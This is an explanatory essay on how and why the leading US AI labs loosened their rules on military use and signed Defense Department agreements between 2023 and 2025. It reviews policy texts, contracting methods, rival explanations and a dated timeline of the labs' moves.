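# Why frontier AI labs turned toward defense work between 2023 and 2025

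## What changed between 2023 and 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, the leading American AI developers went from restricting or avoiding military and intelligence work to permitting and seeking it. These frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). Their main customer for this work is the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025.

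A model that summarizes sales reports for a retailer can summarize field reports for an army, so the restrictions that matter are largely contractual. They are set out in a usage policy, which is the developer's rules for what customers may do with its models. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and explained that a developer writes its policy into its terms of service or a model's licence, and can then limit or close the account of a customer who breaks it. Outsiders can see little of this enforcement, because only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their rules. Klyman also pointed out that a customer in a restricted industry may negotiate a private contract on looser terms, while regulators and the public still assume that the published rules apply. A usage policy is therefore more reliable evidence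 of a company's public position than of what it was willing to sell.

### The rules in 2023

OpenAI had the clearest prohibition. Until 10 January 2024, its policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). It was less clear how firmly OpenAI would enforce the ban. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the armed forces with maps and satellite analysis, told a conference that the agency expected to use ChatGPT-like tools in its work. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that when the outlet asked OpenAI how it would enforce the ban in such a case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

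Meta's ban was worded more broadly. The company released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that let outsiders download the model and run it on their own machines. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbade its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and for anything covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for weapons. The ban would have been hard to enforce, because a company cannot easily monitor how people use a model once they have downloaded it. Klyman counted enforceability as a major limitation of usage policies, especially for open models.

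In both documents, the military clause was listed as an example under a broader heading about physical harm, so a lawyer could have argued that it didn't cover a payroll system for the navy. The Intercept still read OpenAI's wording as a blanket ban, which is the natural reading.

Anthropic had no general ban on military customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in effect from 15 September of that year, prohibited customers from designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons. It also barred businesses from covertly tracking or targeting people, a category that included "battlefield management applications". An army office could have used Claude to translate manuals or draft purchase orders without breaking either rule. The policy restricted the police more than the armed forces, prohibiting every law-enforcement use except back-office work and a few tasks such as searching for missing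 persons.

xAI began operating only in 2023 and has no known ban from that year comparable to OpenAI's or Meta's. Google's rules, by contrast, were already five years old.

### Project Maven and Google's principles

Those rules came out of a staff revolt. In September 2017 Google took a contract under Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that applied machine learning to drone footage, and the news site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018. Employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". According to Fortune (2018), more than 3,000 had signed by April and about a dozen had resigned by mid-May. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* gives a higher count of signatures, and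 Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports dozens of resignations. On 7 June the company published its AI Principles. In a companion post for cloud customers, Google said that it would honour the existing Maven contract but not pursue follow-on work, and that it had seen the need for written principles when it first considered the deal. The idea may well have been older than the revolt, but the pressure very probably forced Google to act, because the staff had demanded a published policy and got one within three months of the news breaking.

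They got less than they had asked for. In the principles, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, for other technology meant mainly to hurt people or directly help hurt them, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google also promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and to look for more of this work. The principles may not have excluded even Maven. Jack Shanahan, the general who led the Defense Department's AI center, insisted in 2019 that Maven "was not a weapons project", and at the same event Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, described the withdrawal as a decision about "a discrete contract". Both remarks appear in Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019).

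Maven continued without Google and is now a permanent military program. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, Palantir, a data-analysis company that has long worked for intelligence agencies and the military, took up the work along with the weapons maker Anduril, Amazon's cloud division and, later, Anthropic.

### Who was already selling

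Google had sought military work for years before it changed its rules on weapons, contrary to the common account that all the labs opposed such work at the start of 2024. At the 2019 event, Walker listed current Defense Department contracts in cybersecurity, business automation and deepfake detection, and said the company was "eager to do more". In November 2021, the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, announced that Google would compete for the department's big cloud-computing contract if invited, and would "proudly work" with the department if it won. GovCon Wire's *Thomas Kurian* quotes the post, which added that the AI Principles would govern the work. In December 2022, Google won a share of the contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, alongside Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The contract covers commercial cloud services, essentially rented storage and computing power, so it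 is not evidence that Google was selling AI for combat.

OpenAI's link to the Defense Department was less direct. The company told The Intercept that it had sold nothing to the department and had no partnerships with defense agencies (*Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military*, 2024). But Microsoft, its largest investor, resold its models. In June 2023 Microsoft announced that customers of Azure Government, its cloud service for federal, state and local agencies, could now use GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Those customers included the Defense Department. An official at the department's Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed to Bloomberg that the center would experiment with the models (*Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies*, 2023).

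In October 2023, at a Defense Department training seminar in Los Angeles, a Microsoft employee presented a slide suggesting that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could make pictures for training battle management systems, the software that gives commanders an overview of a fight and helps them direct fire and troops. Microsoft later said that this was only a potential use and that no such work had begun. OpenAI said that it had no part in the pitch, though The Intercept noted that OpenAI also gave a presentation at the seminar. More importantly, Microsoft said that if the department used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract, Microsoft's usage policy would apply, not OpenAI's. Through 2023, OpenAI's ban on military use therefore covered its direct customers, but a military office could use the same models through Microsoft, OpenAI's chief investor.

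The five companies started from different policies and changed them in different ways, so their turn toward defense work was not the abandonment of one shared principle. OpenAI withdrew an explicit ban on military use. Meta kept its ban in the Llama licence but in November 2024 made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Google, already a supplier, dropped a narrower pledge about weapons in 2025. Anthropic's policy had left room for some military customers, and the company began courting them. A later version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, lets the company tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. xAI had no earlier restriction to reverse.

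### How the Defense Department buys software

The Defense Department has a budget of nearly $1 trillion a year, but it makes most of its purchases slowly. Under the ordinary rules, a company submits a formal bid, documents its costs to show that the price is fair, and may then have to wait while a losing competitor's protest is resolved. Even after building a successful prototype, a company can wait so long for a production contract that suppliers call the gap the Valley of Death. Software companies with plenty of commercial customers had little reason to put up with this.

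Other transaction agreements are the main way around it. These are federal purchasing agreements exempt from most standard contracting rules, including the statute that requires competition. NASA first used them in the 1950s. The two sides can negotiate nearly everything, including who owns the data and intellectual property. The Defense Department long used them only for research and prototypes, until a provision in the 2016 defense authorization act let it move a successful prototype straight into production.

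According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an office now typically announces a problem it wants solved, and companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides and video demonstrations. The office may choose several companies, each of which signs a prototype agreement. Because the opening round counts as competitive, a prototype that works can lead to a production deal without a second competition. The Defense Department made about 1,700 awards of this kind in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024.

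Frank Kendall, who ran defense acquisition under President Obama and encouraged these faster agreements in some cases, warned that they carry a risk of corruption and of contracts too poorly written to hold a supplier to account. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had or what they were worth. The agreements also do not appear in USA Spending, the public database where researchers usually look up government contracts.

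The labs' most important buyer is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). A spokesperson told The Intercept that its mission is to "accelerate the adoption of data, analytics, and AI" across the Defense Department. That mission covers training as well as buying, and the office's work includes seminars on AI for military personnel. The contact on Microsoft's DALL-E slides was a naval officer who belonged to CDAO and led the department's task force on generative AI.

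Press reports of defense deals usually give the contract ceiling, the most the government may spend, which can be far more than it ever pays. For example, Google shares a $9 billion ceiling with three other companies on a Pentagon cloud contract. ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract* reports a department spokesperson's confirmation that the ceiling is shared, while CRN's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Winners In Pentagon JWCC Contract* reported "ceilings" of $9 billion, which could be read as $9 billion each. The department made no binding commitment to spend on the day of the award and instead commits money order by order. Sweetspot, a company that helps contractors track federal business, puts the total for all four companies at $743.9 million over 190 orders, or about 8 percent of the ceiling. A vendor's tally is a weak source, but even a large error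 would leave the total far below the ceiling.

Searching for a lab's name among the Defense Department's contractors can understate the lab's defense work. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, reported that the department had 83 active contracts for generative AI in October 2024 and that OpenAI was not on the list. By then, however, OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, and Microsoft and Palantir were offering defense and intelligence agencies a package for classified work that included GPT-4. In such arrangements, the other company signs the contract, and the lab's share of the money may never become public.

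By June 2025 OpenAI had a $200 million Defense Department award. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and other leading AI companies had removed or loosened their rules on military use over the previous two years. At the end of 2025 five labs were supplying the US defense or intelligence establishment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had agreements with CDAO, and Meta had opened Llama to national security agencies.

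## The explanations and what each one predicts

Most explanations of the labs' turn toward defense work start with what the labs stood to gain, whether that was payment, help building data centers or lighter regulation. Others put more weight on events outside the companies, such as the war in Ukraine or Donald Trump's return to office.

### Payment, and the value of a large customer

*How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González, 2024) focuses on financial incentives. Brown University's Costs of War project published the paper, by San José State University anthropologist Roberto González, in April 2024. González argues that the military-industrial complex, the network of shared interests between the armed forces and their suppliers, has been spreading from Washington to Silicon Valley. Conventional weapons still take much of the defense budget,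 but the Defense Department increasingly wants systems that use AI. Large technology companies profit from meeting that demand, and González stresses that venture capital and private equity firms and the start-ups they fund do too.

González wrote three months after OpenAI dropped its ban and before Meta and Google changed their rules, and so could not have tailored the account to the later cases. But the account covers the technology industry as a whole, and it fits a drone start-up, which may have no customer except the military, better than it fits OpenAI, which sells to almost everyone. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* applies the argument directly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, arguing that they could not resist the prospect of lavish military funding.

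Anyone who makes this claim needs to specify which money they mean. If the payments turn out to be small compared with a lab's other income, a defender can reply that the lab was anticipating larger contracts. That may be right, given the size of the defense budget. But then no evidence about payments could count against the explanation, so it needs other support, such as a lab's internal forecasts or how it acts when a profitable contract comes with terms it dislikes.

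A small defense contract can also lead to more business. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told GZERO Media that AI companies are more likely to win other contracts once buyers see their products as "defense-grade".

The economist David Teece gives a different reason why a large customer matters. His *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018) is mainly about wireless technology and draws on work by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg on general-purpose technologies. These technologies, such as steam power and electricity, serve many industries, keep improving, and make it easier to invent other things. Each industry decides how much to buy based on the technology as it stands. If they all bought more at once, the developer would earn more and improve the technology faster, which would benefit everyone, but no industry has much reason to go first.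 One very large and demanding buyer gets around this problem. Teece's example is the Defense Department, whose early purchases of transistors and microprocessors helped those technologies develop.

Teece adds that the inventors of such technologies usually keep little of the value they create. The glassmaker Pilkington invented a process that eventually cut the cost of making flat glass by about 75 percent, and licensed it for 6 percent of revenues. Teece concludes that private companies will invest too little in these technologies without government support.

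The parallel with transistors is loose, because ChatGPT already had a mass market when OpenAI dropped its ban. Teece is also explaining how fast a technology develops rather than what its developer wants. The argument would be stronger if the labs had sought out technically hard military problems and used the results in their commercial products. If the armed forces mostly wanted help with press releases and personnel forms, two uses that GZERO Media mentions, they were like any other office customer.

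### Srnicek and the end of open markets

In *Silicon Empires* (2026), Nick Srnicek, who writes on the economics of digital platforms, begins with costs and moves on to geopolitics. He divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, data centers, models and applications. Nvidia dominates chips, and three cloud companies hold most of the data center market. The model layer is far more crowded, with as many as 96 organizations releasing models in 2023. Competition there pushes prices down, but development costs stay enormous. Radical Philosophy's *AI interregnum* (2026), a review of the book, puts the cost of Google's Gemini 1.0 at $200 million. Companies in this position need backers who will wait years for a return. In 2023, Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI.

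Srnicek doesn't seem to regard defense contracts as a major source of finance, although a government can also be a patient backer. In The Blockchain Socialist's 2026 podcast episode *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, he said that AI needed more money than venture capital could provide, and that the money was coming from private capital markets, sovereign wealth funds and the revenues of big technology companies. He did not mention the military, although by then all five labs had supplied defense or intelligence agencies.

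Cost also does little to explain the timing. Models had been getting more expensive for years, but OpenAI, Meta and Google all rewrote their rules between January 2024 and February 2025. Either something else changed in that period or the companies were reacting to one another. Srnicek himself thinks the economics of the industry is only part of the explanation. He says that if he had written the book a decade earlier, he would have stopped at the four layers.

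The deeper change, in his view, is the collapse of what he calls the Silicon Valley consensus, a shared belief in free trade and the free flow of data across borders. According to Public Seminar, which also reviewed the book, he sees it giving way to a nationalism that is hostile to China and favors state intervention in the economy. AI companies now need land, water, minerals and energy in quantities they can get only if a government secures supply chains, grants tax breaks and overrides local opposition. This suggests how a change in beliefs about trade could lead to defense work. A company that hopes to sell everywhere has a reason not to look like one country's military supplier, but that reason weakens once it depends on that country's government for electricity and expects to lose some foreign markets anyway.

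Srnicek expects companies to respond differently. Nvidia and Amazon want to build and sell infrastructure around the world, so they prefer diplomacy and open trade. Start-ups such as OpenAI have come to rely on a nationalist vision of technology and want to restrict foreign access to American hardware. If he is right, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI should have moved into defense work sooner and further than Google, which sells cloud services worldwide. But Google already had a share of the Defense Department's 2022 cloud contract, which fits poorly with that prediction.

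The comparison with China helps his case. He finds an alliance between the state and technology companies there too, though the Chinese government imposed it by fining companies and blocking the financial firm Ant Group's $34 billion share sale in 2020. If companies in both countries drew closer to their governments, an explanation confined to American elections or office politics is probably too narrow.

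A collapse of belief is very hard to date. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, more than a year before OpenAI changed its policy. The second Trump administration later loosened the restrictions and reversed its own ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, so the belief in open trade had not collapsed everywhere. Without separate evidence of when lab executives gave up that belief, the only sign that they did is the behavior Srnicek wants to explain.

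### Security status and regulation

*Silicon Valley’s national security pivot will only accelerate* (2024), published by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that AI companies stand to gain more than contracts, because a government that sees leadership in AI as almost a matter of national survival will not want to constrain the companies that provide it. The article, published the month Trump won the election, predicts that he will remove most of President Biden's rules on AI and expand energy supplies. It also notes that OpenAI and others wanted Washington to pay more of the cost of AI infrastructure.

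The labs could gain lighter regulation, but that may not be why they took the work. Security status applies to the technology as a whole, so a lab could leave the military work to its rivals and still benefit from the looser rules, unless the government specifically rewarded its suppliers. The status also brings restrictions. Chatham House expected the government to limit foreign access to more technologies as it came to see more of them as strategic.

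Securitization theory describes how an issue acquires this status. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, the international relations scholars who developed it in the 1990s, argued that an issue, however dangerous it is, becomes a security issue only when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually a state, and a relevant audience accepts this. The audience will then tolerate exceptional measures it would otherwise reject. Buzan and Wæver leave aside whether the threat is real.

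With AI, the speakers would be officials and lab executives, and the threat would be Chinese leadership in the technology. The exceptional measures might include purchases outside the normal rules or fast permits for power plants. The theory helps explain how work that OpenAI and Meta prohibited in 2023 became respectable. It explains much less about why anyone wanted the work, because an executive can talk about China out of conviction or to win a contract. The theory also requires the talk of survival to come first and the rules to change once an audience has accepted it. A lab that loosened its rules quietly and explained itself months later would fit the theory badly.

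### War, politics and the workforce

Sheera Frenkel's August 2025 report for The New York Times, which San Jose Inside republished as *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*, lists several causes without ranking them. Engineers and executives told Frenkel that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had convinced them that the military with the most advanced technology would win the next war. The political climate had also changed, and some executives and investors had begun to support right-wing candidates openly. Competition with China led many people in the industry to see the US government as an ally, and investors were eyeing the 2026 defense budget.

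Most of the other explanations lack first-hand accounts like these. But people gave these accounts in 2025, when a change of heart about the military was good for business, and were recalling what they had thought a year or more earlier. Dates offer a partial check. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and OpenAI's ban was still in force almost two years later. Meta wrote its ban into the Llama 2 licence in July 2023, well into the war's second year. The war did not immediately turn either company toward defense work, though it may have changed minds gradually.

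Trump's election came too late to have started the defense turn, though it could have sped it up. Tech Policy Press puts the turning point at his return to office, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon announced partnerships with defense technology companies such as Palantir and Anduril within six weeks of the vote. But some of those deals were probably under negotiation before election day, and OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use ten months earlier. Chatham House saw Trump's plans as largely a continuation of Biden's, since Biden had also justified chip subsidies and export controls on security grounds.

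Two more explanations concern people inside the labs. The first is that leaders who expect governments to eventually take control of advanced AI may want to work with the security agencies early, while they can still influence the terms. This motive should be strongest at labs whose leaders think very powerful AI is close, and it could apply even if the contracts paid almost nothing.

The other is a decline in employee leverage, the ability of staff to change a company's decisions through protest, refusal or the threat to leave. Google's managers were eager for more defense work in 2019, a year after the staff revolt over Project Maven. If staff later lost much of their power, executives could take on the defense work that some of them had already wanted. Less employee leverage would remove an obstacle, but executives would still need a reason to want the work.

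### Copying and competition

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become so alike partly because of pressure from governments and others they depend on. They also argued that organizations unsure of what to do copy others that look successful, and that professionals with similar training and contacts carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

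Palantir is the most likely company for the labs to have imitated. In August 2025 its market value exceeded $375 billion, more than that of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics combined, according to Frenkel's report in San Jose Inside. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had told shareholders in May that some in Silicon Valley had begun "following our lead", though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Imitation is also hard to separate from money as an explanation, since a company may copy Palantir simply because Palantir got rich.

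Competition can produce the same pattern. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* (Hays, 2024) compares the pursuit of military contracts to a land grab, in which each company hurries to win business before its rivals do. A lab might follow a rival because it fears losing business, in which case it should pursue particular contracts. It might also follow because the rival's move has made military work look normal, in which case it might loosen its policy and borrow the rival's justification without a particular contract in mind. Neither motive explains why the first lab turned toward military work.

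### How several causes can hold at once

Most of these explanations are compatible. Some describe background conditions, which make a change possible or attractive, often years before it happens, and others describe triggers, which explain its timing. The easier buying rules of 2016, for example, cannot explain why OpenAI dropped its ban in January 2024, but they may have made the Defense Department a customer worth pursuing. Triggers such as an election or a rival's announcement might have changed nothing if the labs had not already wanted the work.

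The mix of causes can also differ between companies. Meta lets people download Llama for free, so contract revenue was probably not its main reason for opening the model to national security agencies. We can infer little from this about OpenAI's reasons, since OpenAI charges for its models.

Motives are very hard to tell apart when they favor the same decision. A lab that wants revenue, fears China and hopes for a quick connection to the power grid has three reasons to sign the same contract. Decisions in which motives conflict are more revealing. For example, a lab that turns away Chinese-owned customers gives up revenue, and one that refuses a term the Defense Department insists on can lose both revenue and political goodwill.

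The table lists each explanation's testable predictions about timing, payments, differences between companies, and behavior when motives conflict. If a row omits one of these, that explanation makes no definite prediction about it.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract revenue | Labs loosen their rules shortly before bidding. Payments, or internal forecasts of them, are large beside other income. The labs shortest of cash move first and accept terms they dislike. | Payments and forecasts are both small. Rich companies move as early as loss-making ones. A lab gives up a valuable contract on principle. |
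| A large, demanding customer | Labs take on hard technical work even when it pays badly, and use the results in commercial products. | The military mostly buys ordinary chatbots for office work. |
| Dependence on the state as open markets close | Labs turn to defense as their data-center plans grow and trade barriers rise, even if direct payments are small. Start-ups go further than companies with large foreign sales. | Labs without defense work get land and power just as easily. Companies with worldwide sales move first. |
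| Lighter regulation | Labs cite national security when lobbying against rules, and seek more defense work when new rules threaten. | The labs most involved in defense also support binding regulation, or labs that stay out get the same relief. |
| Federal demand and political pressure | Changes cluster after directives and elections. The labs most exposed to government decisions move fastest, and give way when officials object to their rules. | Labs change their rules before the directives appear. A lab defies the government and accepts the cost. |
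| Rivalry with China | Labs give up Chinese customers and investors, and support export controls that cost them money. | Labs raise the Chinese threat mainly when asking for favors, and keep profitable links with China. |
| Expected state control of advanced AI | Leaders discuss government control before their policies change. Labs that expect powerful AI soon move first, and value access to officials above payment. | The discussion starts only after the contracts, or labs with no such expectation move just as early. |
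| Wars in Ukraine and Gaza | Labs loosen their rules soon after AI and drones prove useful in battle, and staff and executives mention the wars at the time. | Labs keep or add bans long after the fighting starts, and mention the wars only in hindsight. |
| Weaker employee leverage | Protests shrink or fail before policies change. Labs where staff are best organized move last. | Staff still force changes to contracts, or had never objected to the work. |
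| Securitization | Officials and executives describe AI as a matter of national survival, their audience accepts it, and the rules change afterwards. | Labs change their rules quietly and adopt the language of survival later. |
| Copying and competition | One lab moves and the others soon follow with similar wording, even where payments are small. | Labs act without regard to one another, or all respond separately to the same outside event. |

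## The order in which the labs changed their rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google changed their rules on defense work, in that order, between January 2024 and February 2025. xAI had no restriction to lift and joined the other suppliers in July 2025. These dates can rule out some explanations of the turn toward defense and weaken others, because a cause has to come before its effect.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, January to June 2024

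On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" when it rewrote its usage policy. The new policy prohibited customers from using the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI did not announce the removal. When The Intercept asked about it, Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said the company had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, but declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

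In a later email, Felix gave a different reason, saying that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Army Technology published a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI said it was "already working with DARPA" and that its old rule had left unclear whether such work was allowed. If that is accurate, OpenAI changed the rule partly to fit a project it had already begun.

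The new wording allowed any military use that did not involve weapons, injury to people, destruction of property or breaking into computer systems. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that this could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the product didn't directly involve weapons development. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the company had moved from a clear prohibition to an emphasis on flexibility and compliance with the law. Because much of warfare is legal, requiring compliance with the law restricts a military customer less than a prohibition does.

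Anthropic instead added a clause to its usage policy, effective 6 June 2024, that was not in the September 2023 version. The clause allows contracts that adapt Anthropic's restrictions to the "public mission and legal authorities" of "certain governmental customers", if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic kept the ban on "battlefield management applications" and moved it from a list of rules for businesses to the rules for all users.

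The weapons clause changed slightly. In 2023 Anthropic told customers not to "design, market, help distribute or utilize" weapons. The 2024 list was "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute", which no longer covered using them. A lawyer might read the omission as permission to use them, but the company doesn't seem to have intended that, because later that month it still described the use of weapons as forbidden.

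Customers could easily have missed the government clause. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, Anthropic's support article summarizing the new policy, listed more detailed rules, a new category of high-risk uses and new disclosure requirements, but did not mention the clause.

Anthropic explained the change publicly about three weeks later, in a post that Best of AI's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* (2024) dates to 26 June. Selected government agencies could now use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The restrictions on weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. The exceptions covered only models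 that Anthropic rated at AI Safety Level 2 on its own scale of how dangerous a model could be. Two such models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were now on sale in Amazon's online marketplace for US intelligence agencies.

OpenAI relaxed a rule for all its customers at once and published the new rule in full. Anthropic kept its public rules but made exceptions for a few agencies, in contracts that only it and those agencies could read.

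### Three announcements in 30 days

Meta came next, on 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could now use Meta's models. This was an exception to Meta's usual ban on military use, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*.

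The exception was broad. Clegg said one contractor, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify "adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is closer to combat than anything Anthropic had described in June. He asked governments to use AI ethically and in line with international law, but his post did not list any military uses that remained off limits.

Meta had its own reason to speak that week. On 1 November Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), a commentary from the Washington security think tank CNAS, reports that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the case showed the need for the ENFORCE Act. That bill could have stopped American companies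 from releasing models for download. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta presented downloadable models as an American security asset.

The Reuters story probably affected the timing of Meta's announcement, but it is unlikely to have caused the policy. Clegg named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, and Meta could hardly have recruited them all in three days. Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its internal AI system, and Oracle was already using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents. Meta (2024) had told the US Commerce Department in March that federal agencies were building tools on Llama 2, though it described these as tools for efficiency and public services and did not mention defense.

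On 7 November, two days after the vote, Anthropic announced an arrangement with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to let US intelligence and defense agencies use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI Platform. The models would run on servers accredited to Impact Level 6, a Defense Department security standard for classified data. According to the companies' release, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (Business Wire), agencies could use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials make decisions "in time-sensitive situations".

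Anthropic did not need a new public rule for this, because its June clause already let it write different terms for government customers. In June the company had described intelligence analysis by a few selected agencies, but now the defense agencies were customers too, and they could use Claude through software many of them already used. The companies did not say in the release which restrictions Anthropic had adapted.

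OpenAI followed on 4 December with its first publicly announced partnership with a weapons maker, Anduril. The two companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and Lattice software to improve defenses against drones. The release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), describes the aim as protecting American and allied personnel from attacks by drones and other aircraft. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that the system could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024).

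OpenAI kept its ban on developing or using weapons, so it must have regarded a system for defending against drones as something other than a weapon. Suchman had expected this kind of reading in January, and had also called it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems it depends on. A project to protect soldiers from attack would have been very hard to justify under the pre-2024 wording, but whether the new wording allowed it depended on what OpenAI meant by a weapon.

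### Google in February 2025

Google's 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance was in a section of its AI Principles headed "applications we will not pursue". It ruled out AI meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). By 4 February 2025, Google had removed the section. *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Werdmuller, 2025) quotes a TechCrunch report that the section was still on the site the week before and that Bloomberg first noticed the removal.

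Google announced that it was revising its principles in a long post about its annual report on responsible AI. But Google's *Responsible AI* does not contain the words "weapon" or "surveillance", and a reader who had never seen the old list would not learn that Google had removed anything. The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) compared the old wording with the new post.

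Google replaced the list with a balancing test. It promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh" the risks. It would also consider whether a customer needed specially built technology or only a widely available product. The new principles do not rule out any category of military work. Google could still refuse to build a weapon, but employees and journalists who objected to one could no longer cite a written rule against it.

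### Four agreements with one buyer

CDAO, rather than the labs, set the schedule for their 2025 agreements. On 16 June the Defense Department announced an other transaction agreement with OpenAI. The next day a CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the office would announce partnerships with other frontier AI companies "in the coming weeks" (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*). On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same ceiling as OpenAI's.

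CDAO wanted all four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own instead of answering one question at a time. More than 400 pages of contract papers, which The Intercept (2026) obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, show that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage". It is hard to infer from these similarities whether the labs copied one another, because they were responding to the same customer.

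Anthropic, Google and xAI were almost certainly talking to CDAO before OpenAI's June award became public. McKay reports in *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government* that 12 companies competed for that award. McKay thought OpenAI's success would put pressure on Anthropic and other rivals. It may have, but the three labs received their own awards only 28 days later, after the official had promised more partnerships.

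None of the companies needed to drop a rule that summer. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that all uses would have to comply with its policies, including the weapons ban. The CDAO official said that access to OpenAI's staff would help increase the "lethality" of the armed forces. Both statements could be true, since software that speeds up planning can make an army more lethal without being a weapon. Together they show how much military work the remaining ban allowed.

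Anthropic considered loosening its rules further after it had signed its contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that the company planned to let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude to conduct cyber operations with a human involved. Previously, they could use it only for work such as analyzing cyber threats. Claude would also be able to make recommendations about foreign intelligence. A source told Axios that Anthropic had been considering the changes for months because AI had become more capable and reliable across the industry. Because the contract came before the planned change, a search for rule changes made just before a bid would miss this kind of commercial pressure.

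### Testing for imitation

The table shows the time between each move and the one before it, and between each move and the presidential election of 5 November 2024. The date used for Anthropic's move is that of the policy, not the later post.

| Move | Date | Days since the previous move | Days from the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops "military and warfare" | 10 January 2024 | – | 300 before |
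| Anthropic adds its government clause | 6 June 2024 | 148 | 152 before |
| Meta opens Llama to US defense users | 4 November 2024 | 151 | 1 before |
| Anthropic joins Palantir and Amazon | 7 November 2024 | 3 | 2 after |
| OpenAI joins Anduril | 4 December 2024 | 27 | 29 after |
| Google drops its list of banned uses | 4 February 2025 | 62 | 91 after |
| OpenAI's agreement with CDAO | 16 June 2025 | 132 | 223 after |
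| Anthropic, Google and xAI agree with CDAO | 14 July 2025 | 28 | 251 after |

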